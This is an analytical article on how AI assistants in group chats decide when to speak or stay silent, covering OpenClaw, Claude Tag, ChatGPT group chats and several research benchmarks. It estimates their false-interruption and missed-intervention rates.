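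The send command has the advantage because the assistant should rarely speak. Suppose that in the group with 200 messages a day, of which 4 need an answer, the model always makes the right decision but carries it out wrongly 1% of the time. With a NO_REPLY token, it sends about 2 stray messages a day across the 196 times it should stay silent. With a send command, it fails to send 0.04 answers a day, or one every 25 days. If the error rates are equal, the send command is worse only when a lost answer does more than 49 times as much harm as a stray message.

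The slip rates may be far from equal, though. A model that failed to call the tool half the time would lose two of the four answers every day. OpenClaw doesn't publish how often different models make this mistake.

OpenClaw also keeps the private text from a silent room event out of the chat history it gives the model. Otherwise, the model might read an answer it had drafted but never sent and respond as if the group had already seen it. On Telegram, a model handling a room event does receive its own recent posts along with everyone else's, which should make it less likely to repeat itself.

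### Answers written but never sent

Requiring an explicit send command creates a new failure, in which the model writes a good answer as ordinary text, as it would in any other chat, but doesn't call the tool that sends it to the group. OpenClaw's *Configuration* attributes this to weaker models that can answer the question but don't understand that they must send the answer separately.

The problem is most obvious when an operator applies the same rule to ordinary requests, because someone can mention the assistant by name, see the typing indicator and then get no reply. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Groups* made this rule the default for all group messages. By release 2026.6.9, OpenClaw had gone back to posting final text automatically for ordinary requests, although the introduction to its guide still described the tool as the default. OpenClaw doesn't explain the change, but unsent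 answers seem a likely reason.

Operators can still choose the stricter rule, and since release 2026.4.29 OpenClaw has let them apply it to every kind of chat. The project recommends the rule only for models that call tools reliably. Its example was GPT 5.5 in June and is now GPT-6 Astra. For other models, it recommends leaving automatic posting on. That works for ordinary requests, but ambient room events always require the tool, so a group with a weaker model would do better without those events.

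OpenClaw tries to recover an unsent answer only when someone should have received one. It calls the model once more and asks it either to send a reply or to answer exactly NO_REPLY, so the explicit-send design still relies on the token it was meant to replace. If the second attempt fails, the user gets the missing-answer notice. OpenClaw never posts the original private text automatically. This is frustrating when the text contains a good answer, but the model was told the text would stay private, and it might equally be a comment about the people in the chat.

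Room events get no second attempt. Retrying every private text would mean prompting the model again after most of its correct silences, which would add cost and give it another chance to speak needlessly. But this means that unprompted warnings, the main reason to let an assistant follow the whole conversation, have the least protection against getting lost.

Some configurations can keep an agent silent permanently. OpenClaw's preset tool collection for coding does not include the message tool, so an agent with that preset can follow an ambient room but can never post in response to what it reads there. For ordinary requests, OpenClaw detects the missing tool and goes back to automatic posting, but room events have no such fallback. If the operator forgets to turn off the mention rule, the model never receives messages that don't mention the agent. A very busy conversation can temporarily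 cause the same problem, because OpenClaw's queue holds 20 messages by default and, when it is full, OpenClaw discards room events before user requests.

An operator can find some of these failures in the logs. If text from the model appears next to `didSendViaMessagingTool: false`, the model wrote something but did not send it. When a mention produced only a typing indicator, the entry to look for ends in `queuedFinal=false, replies=0`. Either entry shows that Slack or Discord did not lose the message.

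In an ambient room, however, the first of these entries also appears when the model is right to stay silent, because a private "nothing for me here" leaves the same entry as an unsent warning. On a day with 196 correct silences and one lost answer, up to 197 entries could look alike. To estimate the missed intervention rate, someone would have to read the conversation around all or a sample of the silences and decide whether the group had needed a message.

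## Assistants in shared channels: Claude Tag, ChatGPT group chats and GroupGPT

Anyone who runs OpenClaw can read the code that decides what reaches a group chat, but users of commercial assistants such as Claude Tag have to rely on what the company publishes. Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026 and still labels it a public beta. It adds the Claude model to a team's Slack channels, where Claude takes on tasks and sometimes replies to messages that nobody addressed to it.

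### When Claude Tag replies

According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, whether someone needs to mention Claude depends on where they write. Claude always answers direct messages. In a thread it has already joined, it normally answers without another mention. It replies to a new top-level message in a channel only if it judges that it can answer a question or pick up a task, so anyone who needs a reply there should write @Claude.

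Mentioning Claude does not always get a response. Claude does not react if someone edits a message to add the mention. By default, it is also off in channels that include guests from outside the organisation and in channels shared with another company. Anthropic notes that in the shared channels Claude doesn't tell users it is off, so a person who asks it a direct question there gets no response.

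The way Claude judges top-level messages changed in August. Previously, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), a small classifier looked at each new message by itself and decided whether Claude should respond. In the announcement's example, two engineers, Priya and Devon, are working on the same bug. Priya posts a theory and Devon posts evidence that bears on it, but neither has time to investigate and neither asks for help. The classifier kept Claude silent both times, which was reasonable for each message alone but missed the connection between them.

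Anthropic removed the classifier. Claude now reads messages in the context of the channel, along with its memory and standing instructions, and then replies briefly, starts longer work in a thread, passes the message to work already under way, or says nothing. Brief replies are meant for answers that are short, verifiable and new to the channel, which should reduce repetition. Passing messages to existing work should also keep two reports of one bug from starting two investigations.

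Anthropic grades Claude's choices on how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better placed to respond. The announcement also gives a rare hint about which error Anthropic considers worse: "An annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one." In the notation used earlier, F is larger than M, so Claude should speak only when a message is more likely than not to be needed. That threshold is sensible for office chatter, but a channel that handles outages or payments may need a much lower one.

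Anthropic reports that Claude is now "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to reply unprompted, but doesn't give a starting point or define "better". If the old system made the wrong choice on 10% of messages and the new one makes 30% fewer errors, a channel with 200 messages a day would see 14 errors instead of 20. If accuracy instead rose by 30%, from 60% to 78%, errors in the same channel would fall from 80 to 44. In either case, customers can't tell from the figure whether the remaining errors are unneeded replies or failures to reply when needed.

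### Two ways it becomes quieter

Members can quiet Claude themselves. If someone tells it in a thread to respond only when mentioned, the rule applies just to that thread. If they ask it to remember the rule for the channel, it applies to everyone's new threads, but Claude keeps following threads it had already joined. Members can also give it narrower permission, such as to join discussions about software deployment, or turn off the "Respond automatically" setting.

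A member's saved request for quiet is held in channel memory, which Anthropic ranks below an administrator's or channel's custom instructions. A custom instruction to be proactive could therefore override the request.

Claude also turns off its own unprompted replies in a channel if the messages there stop giving it questions to answer or tasks to pick up. Anthropic did not describe this in the June version of its guide but had documented it by July. Mentioning Claude turns the unprompted replies back on for the whole channel, even if the person only wanted one answer. A rule that a member saved stays in force until someone changes it.

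It makes sense for Claude to turn itself off after a few quiet weeks in a channel where it has no role, but this is risky where useful moments are rare and important. Suppose Claude does this in a channel that a finance team uses mostly to confirm that invoices have arrived. Someone then writes that they are about to pay a supplier using new bank details from an email. A colleague had posted earlier that this supplier never changes its details by email. If Claude were still on, it could connect the two messages and warn of a likely fraud. But nobody mentions Claude, because nobody suspects a problem. An unprompted warning is most valuable in this situation, and after the switch-off the missed intervention rate for such warnings is 100% until somebody mentions Claude.

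Anthropic doesn't say how many uneventful messages it takes for Claude to turn itself off. Suppose one message in 300 deserves an unprompted reply and Claude turns itself off after 100 in a row that don't. The chance that none of the first 100 messages deserves a reply is (299/300)^100, or about 72%, so Claude would usually turn itself off before it had a chance to help. Because the switch-off depends on Claude repeatedly concluding that it has nothing to add, a model that wrongly dismisses useful moments is also more likely to stop looking for them.

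Members may not notice when Claude quiets itself, because the guide describes no notice for this case. When a guest joins a channel where Claude had been replying, Claude normally posts a notice about how it will respond from then on, which Anthropic says saves members from having to work this out from its silence. A team that depends on warnings could set up a routine, Anthropic's term for a task such as watching a channel. A routine runs on its own trigger, so it should still work after Claude has gone quiet in the conversation.

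### ChatGPT in group chats

OpenAI tried a similar idea with the general public. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI began extending it worldwide a week later. ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. Members could mention "ChatGPT" when they wanted an answer and write custom instructions for each group.

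ChatGPT could also react to a message with an emoji, which let it acknowledge the message without writing a full reply. Each response counted towards the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was responding to, so if it misread a remark between friends as a question, one of them could lose part of their allowance to a needless reply.

Since 9 July 2026, nobody has been able to create or join a ChatGPT group chat, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Existing chats are read-only in the UK, but members elsewhere can keep writing while messaging remains enabled. OpenAI says it retired the feature to simplify ChatGPT and doesn't mention how well ChatGPT judged when to speak, so the closure isn't evidence that it judged badly.

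Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a false interruption rate or a missed intervention rate for these products, so outsiders can't tell which assistant makes more of either error. They also can't tell whether Anthropic's change in August reduced both errors or reduced one while increasing the other.

### GroupGPT's separate judge

Research systems offer more to examine. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGPT*, describe a group-chat assistant in which one model decides whether to intervene and another writes the reply. A new message passes through five components:

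1. A processor turns images, memes, videos and voice messages into text.
2. An intervention judge, a small Qwen model, reads the last 20 messages. It chooses to stay silent or picks one of five reasons to speak: emotional support, a suggestion, a factual correction, background knowledge, or calming the tone.
3. At the same time, a privacy transcriber, a small Llama model, replaces personal details in the message with more general wording.
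4. A logger counts how many messages the group and each member have recently sent.
5. If the judge has chosen to speak, GPT-4o writes the reply from up to 50 rewritten messages, the judge's reason and the logger's counts.

The judge is a separate trigger, like the classifier Anthropic removed, but it reads 20 messages, so it could in principle connect Priya's theory with Devon's evidence. The fault in Anthropic's example came from looking at one message at a time, which a separate trigger doesn't have to do.

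If the judge triggers a reply too readily, the rules given to GPT-4o can still restrain what it writes. But if the judge wrongly withholds a reply, the system doesn't call GPT-4o, which receives the message only as history the next time the judge triggers a reply, when it may be too late to help. Shen and colleagues therefore labelled their data to favour intervening too often over missing a need.

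The MUIR dataset contains 2,500 segments from nearly 50 real group chats. GPT-4o labelled where an assistant should step in and why, and three people corrected the labels on the 500 test segments. The labelled interventions are about 6 messages apart on average. At that rate, a group with 1,500 messages a day, the figure Shen and colleagues use for an active chat, would get more than 200 interventions a day.

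They report accuracy and F1 for the choice between speaking and silence, but not the two error rates. The rates can be approximated if F1 treats speaking as the target, as the random-guess scores suggest, and every system faced the same test points. As a share of all points, the true positives are then

TP = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)).

For the judge this gives 65%, so at least 65% of the points called for a message. The same calculation for the human evaluators gives 31% for correct silences, so at most 69% of the points called for a message. These limits give a range for each error rate.

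| System | Accuracy | F1 for speaking | Implied false interruption rate | Implied missed intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 86.4% | 0.89 | 0–12% | 14–20% |
| GroupGPT's judge | 83.4% | 0.89 | 40–47% | 0–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 73.7% | 0.79 | 24–34% | 22–27% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 58.0% | 0.59 | 10–21% | 53–56% |
| Always speaks | 65–69% | 0.79–0.82 | 100% | 0% |

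The judge nearly matches the human evaluators on accuracy and F1, but it makes the opposite mistakes. It rarely stays silent when it should speak, but it speaks at more than 40% of the points where it should be silent, even though the labels already favour speaking. A policy that always speaks would easily beat GPT-4o on both accuracy and F1.

Shen and colleagues attribute the low scores of the large prompted models to conservative behaviour. That is probably right, but some of GPT-4o's "misses" may be restraint that an ordinary group would welcome. They also write that these models' timing accuracy does not exceed 67%, which contradicts their own result for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

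### How GroupGPT scored 4.72 out of 5

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 300 of GroupGPT's replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The replies averaged 4.90 for fluency, 4.79 for coherence, 4.74 for relevance and 4.46 for helpfulness, which gives the paper's headline score of 4.72. Fluency and coherence raise that score, but almost any recent model writes fluently. GPT-4 and the model that wrote the replies are also both from OpenAI, and a language model may give higher scores to text that resembles its own.

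The 300 items were a sample of replies that GroupGPT had sent, so GPT-4 didn't rate any of the times it stayed silent. If GroupGPT sent 1,000 replies in all, it could have scored 4.72 whether the groups needed 1,010 replies or 2,000, even though it would have missed at least 10 in the first case and at least 1,000 in the second.

Staying silent when someone needs help can even raise the score. GPT-4 rated 50 of the 300 replies 3 or lower for helpfulness. Without those 50 replies, GroupGPT's average helpfulness score would have risen to about 4.8. Some of the 50 may have been clumsy answers to people who did need help, and silence would have served those people no better.

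The user study has a milder form of the same problem. Thirty participants chatted in groups of five on topics such as sport, gaming and emotional wellbeing, with at least 300 messages per group. All 30 then joined one channel and exchanged more than 1,500 messages. Afterwards, 64% agreed that the assistant had joined in at the right moments and 9% reported discomfort. People readily notice an irritating remark, but they may never realise that the assistant could have corrected a mistake and didn't. The participants had also signed up to try a chatbot, so they may have tolerated interruptions better than colleagues at work would.

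Another test compared the full system with versions that each lacked one component, using five groups of six people who discussed academic studies. Participants rated the timing of the full system 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.11 for the version without the judge. Removing any other component affected timing much less, so this is the best evidence that the judge helps. However, each version seems to have run in a different group, so differences between the conversations could explain part of the gap.

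### Where the threefold saving comes from

Shen and colleagues estimate that a single large model handling one active group would process about 2 billion tokens a year, against 0.66 billion for GroupGPT. They extrapolated both figures from a sample of 500 messages. The single-model baseline calls the large model for every message, which uses the most tokens. Calling the same model on every third message, as the earlier system MUCA does, would save about as many tokens as GroupGPT, although some replies would arrive late.

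The saving also depends on how often the judge stays silent. In the group described earlier, where 4 of 200 messages needed an answer, an accurate judge would call the large model for 2% of messages and could save far more than two-thirds of its tokens. The judge and the privacy transcriber still process every message, and together they occupied about 18 gigabytes of graphics memory in the user study. GroupGPT took 4.36 seconds on average to respond, against 1.42 for the single model, so in a busy chat the conversation may have moved on before it replies.

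## Prompted models on recorded conversations: the Speak or Stay Silent benchmark

*Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from what people did in real recordings. GroupGPT's training labels for when an assistant should step in came from GPT-4o, and Nama and colleagues used synthetic conversations. The benchmark in *Speak or Stay Silent* has more than 120,000 decision points from episodes of the sitcom *Friends*, earnings calls between companies and financial analysts, and meetings in which volunteers play a product design team.

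At each decision point, the model plays one of the participants, called the target speaker. It reads the transcript up to a pause and answers SPEAK or SILENT. SPEAK is correct if the target speaker talked next in the recording, and SILENT is correct otherwise. Bhagtani and colleagues divide the decision points into four categories. In these invented examples from a design meeting, the target speaker is Ben.

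| Category | What happens before the pause | What Ben does next | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed | Ana asks, "Ben, can the factory make it in blue?" | Answers | SPEAK |
| Expected to contribute | Ben has said the casing will cost €4, and Ana objects that the budget allows €3 | Defends his figure | SPEAK |
| Bystander | Ana and Chloe are discussing the logo, and Ben has taken no part | Listens | SILENT |
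| Mentioned but not addressed | Ana tells Chloe that Ben's drawing has the button on the left | Listens while Chloe replies | SILENT |

This method makes labeling easy because nobody has to judge each case. But the correct answer depends on what happened after the pause, which isn't in the model's input. If Ben had interrupted in the last example to say his drawing was out of date, the correct answer would have been SPEAK, even though the transcript up to the pause would be the same.

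The model also plays a person with a stake in the conversation, whereas an assistant is usually a bystander. The published scores for *Friends* imply a test set of 902 decision points, and the target speaker talks next at 361 of them (40%). In the group chat described earlier, the assistant was needed after 2% of messages. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether a model can follow a conversation than of how often an assistant would annoy people.

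### What eight models did without training

Bhagtani and colleagues first tested eight models zero-shot. On the earnings calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balanced accuracy, 64.45%, and GPT-5.2 reached 56.94%. A policy that always speaks or always stays silent would score 50%.

Most of the models were biased towards speaking. They did worst when the target speaker was mentioned but not addressed, perhaps because they treated the name as a cue to reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro was biased towards silence in the meetings and on the earnings calls, so not all prompted models are biased towards speaking.

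The prompt may have contributed to the bias. It lists nine situations in which the model should speak and four in which it should stay silent. One of the nine is when a short acknowledgement would be natural, but Bhagtani and colleagues removed from the data any turns that contained only fillers. Suppose Ben murmurs "mm-hm" and Ana carries on. With his murmur removed, the data would presumably show that Ben stayed silent, so a model that followed the prompt and spoke would be marked wrong.

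Gemini 3.1 Pro does much better when the rules determine whose turn it is. Shih, Kuan and colleagues found in *MP-Bench* (2026) that it made 98.44% of its turn decisions correctly when given a spoken game's transcript with the speakers labelled. So its much lower score on the earnings calls may be partly due to moments when it isn't clear from the transcript who should speak.

### Did the models ignore the instructions?

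A model might also score badly because it gives too little attention to a long prompt. To test this, Bhagtani and colleagues gave the models the system prompt twice. Overall scores changed by at most about three points, so the researchers inferred that inattention to the prompt was not the cause.

The method comes from *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025). Most language models read from left to right, so they process the early parts of a prompt without access to the later parts. If the prompt appears twice, the model can use all of the first copy while processing the second. When Leviathan and colleagues told models not to reason before answering, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened none. When they asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28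 combinations, hurt in 1 and made no clear difference in 22.

Repeating a prompt rarely helps when a model reasons before answering, and the turn-taking prompt comes close to that condition by asking for a one-sentence reason before the decision. Bhagtani and colleagues also repeated only the system prompt, while the original method repeats the whole input. So the scores might have barely changed even if the models had been neglecting the instructions.

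Repetition also can't help where the instructions and the labels conflict. The paper's example of someone "referenced but not addressed" is a *Friends* scene in which Chandler waits for Joey to realise something and says, "Get there faster Joey!" Joey gasps but says nothing, so the correct answer is SILENT. Yet Chandler is speaking to Joey, as the paper acknowledges when explaining the label, and the prompt tells the model to speak when someone directly addresses the target speaker with a question or request. A model that followed this instruction more closely might be more likely to give the answer marked wrong.

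A more direct test would be to change the instructions and check whether the decisions change. For example, a researcher could tell the model to speak only if the last utterance asks the target speaker a question. If the model kept speaking at other points, it would not be following the instruction, whatever happened in the recording. The prompt also asks the model to say whether the target speaker is an active participant or a bystander. A researcher could use the existing outputs to count how often a model calls the target speaker a bystander to a remark meant for someone else and then answers SPEAK.

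### What training gained and what it cost

Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy by up to 23 points, and that largest gain came from training on the decisions alone. The paper's abstract instead attributes it to training with reasoning traces, short explanations that the model learns to write before its decision.

Bhagtani and colleagues compared the two methods on *Friends* and also trained one model on the decisions from all three sources. They report accuracy and balanced accuracy. Readers can calculate the two error rates from these figures and the number of points of each type.

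| Training, tested on *Friends* | Balanced accuracy | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, decision only | 66.6% | 48% | 19% |
| *Friends*, one-sentence reason and then decision | 68.5% | 20% | 43% |
| All three sources, decision only | 71.4% | 15% | 43% |

Adding the reason raised balanced accuracy by only 1.9 points, which could be chance with a test set of this size. It mainly made the model quieter. The model made 155 fewer needless interruptions but missed 90 more contributions. By the benchmark's labels, this trade is worthwhile only if a missed contribution is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless interruption.

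In the group chat with 200 messages a day, 4 of which need an answer, these rates would produce about 95 needless messages and 3.3 useful ones a day without the reason, and 38 needless messages and 2.3 useful ones with it. The rates would probably differ in a chat with an assistant, but neither result would be tolerable.

It is unclear why the reason made the model quieter. The training explanations may be part of the cause if they resemble the one for Joey, which says that he "does not take the next spoken turn". That describes what happened after the decision point, so a model trained on such explanations could learn to justify silence by assuming that the target speaker stays silent, which is what it is supposed to work out.

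The model trained on all three sources had the highest balanced accuracy on *Friends* without writing a reason, but it still missed 43% of the contributions. Its scores imply that its two error rates were both about 26% in the meetings and about 30% on the earnings calls. But in the meetings it was right at only 48% of the points where the target speaker was mentioned but not addressed.

Bhagtani and colleagues conclude that models must be explicitly trained to judge when to speak. Training clearly made their models better at predicting who spoke next in these recordings. It may also have made them better at judging who should speak, depending on whether the labels reflect that.

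### People disagree with the labels too

Three annotators did the same task on 360 *Friends* items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 60% to 66%, and their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If each annotator answered SPEAK half the time, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two annotators agreed on about three items in four on average.

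The annotators did worst when the target speaker was mentioned but not addressed. On the 100 such items in the sample, they averaged 27.67% correct, or 83 of 300 judgements. Guessing would have given about 150, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the low score. The annotators usually thought that the target speaker should talk, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake because the speaker had stayed silent.

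The labels have a serious limitation because they record only what people did, while a gatekeeper policy needs to know which actions the group would have accepted. In a sitcom, the writers choose who speaks next, often for the sake of a joke, and a line from another character might have been just as natural. In a real meeting, someone may stay silent because they are shy, distracted or slower to start than a colleague. Someone else may talk when they shouldn't, and the benchmark then counts the interruption as correct.

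The annotators' scores also can't be compared directly with the models' scores, because the two samples have different mixtures of categories. The human sample had 100 items from each category except bystanders, which had 60. In the full *Friends* test set, 89% of the points where silence was correct (481 of 541) are of the type that the annotators found hardest, compared with 63% in the human sample.

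If the annotators were right about 90% of the bystander items, their accuracy on all the silent items would be 51% in their own sample but only 35% with the full test set's mixture of items. If their accuracy on the speaking items stayed the same, their balanced accuracy would fall from 63% to about 55%. The speaking items have a different mixture too, so the real change could be larger or smaller. To compare people and models fairly, Bhagtani and colleagues would need to score the models on the same 360 items.

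Even then, a higher score for the model wouldn't show that it had better conversational judgement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people to watch videos from the same collection of design meetings. The video paused after each utterance, and they predicted who would speak next, naming more than one person if they wished. When the speaker changed, their predictions had an F1 score of 60%. Their agreement with each other was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

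A text-only model, Qwen3-14B, did significantly better than these viewers, who were not native English speakers and may have been at a disadvantage. People who take part in meetings all their lives are evidently not very good at predicting the next speaker, but to participate they only have to recognise when it is acceptable to talk.

Some of the missing information is visual. When Fukuda and colleagues told Qwen3-14B where the current speaker was looking, its F1 score on a larger set of meetings rose from 51% to 68%. The models in *Speak or Stay Silent* had only the transcript. Showing them the video might not be enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower F1 score with sound and video (58%) than with only the text and speaker names (65%).

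### Asking the participants

The people who would have received the message are a better source of labels. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected such labels for PITCH, a benchmark that also covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Groups of two to four people discussed research or planned a trip or event in a typed conversation. Afterwards, they wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as information about train times. For each message, each member then marked the best point in the conversation and the range of points where it would have been acceptable, or said it should not appear at all. The benchmark has 384 messages and 1,091 such judgements from 89 people.

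The participants all chose the same best point for only 30% of the messages, but 77% of the messages had at least one point that everyone found acceptable. If a useful message is welcome at any of six consecutive points, staying silent at the first and speaking at the third does no harm. A benchmark with a single correct answer at each point could still count this as one missed contribution and one needless interruption.

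Wang and colleagues gave 15 models the finished messages and asked them to choose when to send each one. In the most realistic test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and could not take back sent messages. Other tests let it see five turns ahead or the whole conversation. People recruited online also took the turn-by-turn test.

| Who chose, and what they could see | Matched a participant's best point | Within a participant's acceptable range |
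|---|---|---|
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, with five turns of lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People recruited online, one turn at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When the models worked one turn at a time, they sent 46.4% of the messages before any participant would have found them acceptable and 1.0% after it was too late for every participant. The people recruited online were also too early 39.7% of the time, so much of the difficulty comes from not knowing where a conversation will go. The best model configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched a participant's best point for 32.8% of the messages, well above the human average.

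The models may have sent these messages early even with a low false interruption rate, because the risk accumulates over turns and a message sent too early can't be taken back. If a message becomes acceptable after 25 turns and the model has a 2.5% chance of sending it at each of those turns, the chance that it arrives too early is 1 − 0.975^25, or about 47%.

The models' reasoning rarely seems to have included waiting as an option. In the reasoning that led to a message, 92.8% of the justifications cited only the message's fit with the current conversation, and 0.14% explicitly weighed waiting for a better moment. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it framed the decision as whether to insert the message now and included no instruction to compare now with later. Wang and colleagues suggest testing other prompts. Five turns of lookahead may have helped so little because the early messages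 were about 15 turns too early on average.

PITCH has its own limits as a test of when an assistant should stay silent. The participants judged the messages after the conversation had ended, but a message sent during it could have changed what people said next. They also rejected a message outright in only 44 of the 1,091 judgements, and otherwise wanted it to appear somewhere. An assistant in a real group will have nothing worth sending on many days, and it has to decide when that is the case.

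## Training models to hold back: DiscussLLM and When2Speak

Wang and colleagues collected enough timing judgements to test a model but too few to train one well. It is cheaper to have a language model write whole conversations, including the lines of an AI participant, so that every turn comes with a label. *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset this way, and *When2Speak* (Nama and colleagues) extended the method. Both projects train a model to output the single character ">" at every turn where the AI participant should say nothing.

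### Conversations written around a trigger

Both datasets start from questions on Yahoo Answers, a former question-and-answer site. Given a question, a language model invents a group of people who might discuss it and picks one of five reasons for the AI to speak: correcting a fact, defining a concept, supplying data, naming a source, or pulling several views together. A model then writes a discussion among two to six people in which someone's remark gives the AI that reason to speak. In DiscussLLM, the AI is called Nexus and speaks exactly once.

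In the paper's example, a group discusses why the American emergency number is 911. Emily thinks AT&T chose it because it is easy to remember. Mike and Sarah have both heard that it was the Titanic's distress signal. Nexus then explains that 911 was easy to remember and to dial, and that AT&T and the communications regulator were both involved in the choice. Nexus speaks at a good moment, but although its message is labeled "factual correction", it mostly repeats Emily's point and never mentions the Titanic.

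When2Speak has longer and more varied conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote at least 20 exchanges for each, with the AI speaking one to three times. The prompt set a randomly chosen style, a tone, and a reaction to the AI's remark, such as a follow-up question or complete indifference. Nama and colleagues cut 16,000 conversations into 216,799 decision points, each with a window of eight messages as context. The AI should stay silent at about 87% of them. In 86% of the cases where the AI speaks, nobody has addressed it by name, so a model can't do well just by looking for its name.

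### A score that permanent silence would win

Patel and colleagues compared two designs. In the first, a single fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model outputs either ">" or a reply. In the second, a separate small text classifier, RoBERTa, reads each turn and calls a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only when it predicts that the AI should speak.

| System | "Interruption accuracy" | Implied false interruption rate | Time per turn | Graphics memory |
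|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 81.72% | 18.28% | 30.12 ms | 15.47 GB |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 96.59% | 3.41% | 30.12 ms | 15.47 GB |
| Classifier plus generator | 93.18% | 6.82% | 5.90 ms | 0.47 GB |

Interruption accuracy is the share of turns requiring silence on which the system stays silent, which equals one minus the false interruption rate. It doesn't count the turns where Nexus should speak, so a program that always printed ">" would score 100%.

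The paper's only other measure of quality is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text. Patel and colleagues calculated it on the dataset's replies, whether or not the system would have spoken at that point. Neither measure would reveal a system that missed every trigger.

The paper concludes that the single model is better at timing its interventions, but the figures don't support this. The single model interrupts half as often as the classifier, but it may just have a higher threshold for speaking. The classifier could presumably match it with a stricter cut-off, though we don't know how many more triggers it would then miss. Even the zero-shot model might have caught more triggers than either trained system.

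Anyone could settle this by retraining the systems and counting the misses. Nama and colleagues list DiscussLLM as having no open data or code, but necla-ml's public *DiscussLLM* repository now provides the training code and links to the dataset.

The memory saving is also smaller than it looks. RoBERTa has about 125 million parameters, which take up roughly 0.47 GB at four bytes each, so the figure seems to cover only the classifier. The generator needs about as much memory as the single model and must be loaded before the system can speak. The time saving is more useful, because the AI is silent at most turns and the classifier handles those alone.

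### The same model, always silent and almost never silent

Nama and colleagues do report both error rates for When2Speak. Their zero-shot prompt tells the model that it is an AI participant in a group discussion and should contribute meaningfully but show restraint. The model should output "<" to speak if it has something valuable to add, someone needs help, or there is a natural opening, and ">" to stay silent if the conversation is going well without it. The "natural opening" condition is loose, since a typed conversation has an opening after almost every message.

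The models failed in opposite ways. Qwen3-4B had a false interruption rate of 0.897, while Qwen3-8B never spoke. Qwen3-8B still scored a macro-F1 of 0.466, above the 0.325 of Llama-3.3-70B, which spoke at 75% of the points where it should have been silent.

Qwen3-8B spoke far too often, however, when Mendi and Bent (2026) gave it a shorter prompt on the same data in *Why2Speak*, a follow-up by two members of the same team. The shorter prompt calls the model an "epistemic facilitator" and asks it to decide whether to intervene now, without mentioning restraint. Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the points where it should have been silent and stayed silent at only 2.6% of the points where it should have spoken. The wording is the most likely cause, although the two experiments may also have differed in other settings.

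When the model reasoned before deciding, its false interruption rate fell to 23.2%, but it missed 57.9% of the messages it should have sent. The miss rates are rough, because the published figures are consistent with a sample of 400 decision points in which a message was due at only 38.

Results under this prompt also varied between OpenAI's models. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o missed every message it should have sent in its sample, while GPT-5.1 missed 31% and interrupted at 47% of the points where it should have stayed silent.

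### From too talkative to too quiet

Nama and colleagues trained one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on the When2Speak labels, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the answers that scored well. The table converts the published rates into errors per 1,000 decision points, of which 130 call for a message.

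| Stage | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Needless messages | Missed messages | Macro-F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.731 | 0.128 | 636 | 17 | 0.337 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.044 | 0.521 | 38 | 68 | 0.740 | 1.65 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.227 | 0.186 | 197 | 24 | 0.673 | 1.64 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, regardless of how willing they are to say yes. It can be calculated from the two error rates:

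d′ = z(1 − MIR) − z(FIR)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The measure is 0 when the model can't tell the two kinds of point apart. It assumes that the model's tendency to speak follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds.

By this measure, the model learned a lot from fine-tuning about which moments call for a message, but reinforcement learning didn't improve that judgment further and only made the model more likely to speak.

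The fine-tuned model is quiet because ordinary training teaches it to estimate the probability that a message is due, and it then outputs whichever character is more likely. It therefore speaks only when that probability is above one half, which is Horvitz's threshold when both errors are equally bad. Since silence is right 87% of the time, it needs strong evidence to speak.

Suppose a type of remark is three times as common at moments when the AI should speak as at moments when it should not. If 13% of the training examples call for speaking, the probability that the AI should speak after such a remark is 3 × 0.13 / (3 × 0.13 + 0.87), or 31%. The model stays silent, even though the remark is evidence that it should speak. If half the examples had called for speaking, the probability would have been 75%, and the model would have spoken.

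After the same training, the larger Llama-3.3-70B still missed 48.8% of the messages it should have sent. Fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters became permanently silent.

Whether the fine-tuned model is too quiet depends on how bad it is to miss a needed comment compared with making an unneeded one. The model makes the fewest errors in total, 106 per 1,000 points compared with 221 after reinforcement learning. If both errors are equally bad, reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, made the model worse.

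### What the reward did and didn't change

Nama and colleagues wanted to correct the model's caution with a reward made up of four terms.

| Term | Value | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
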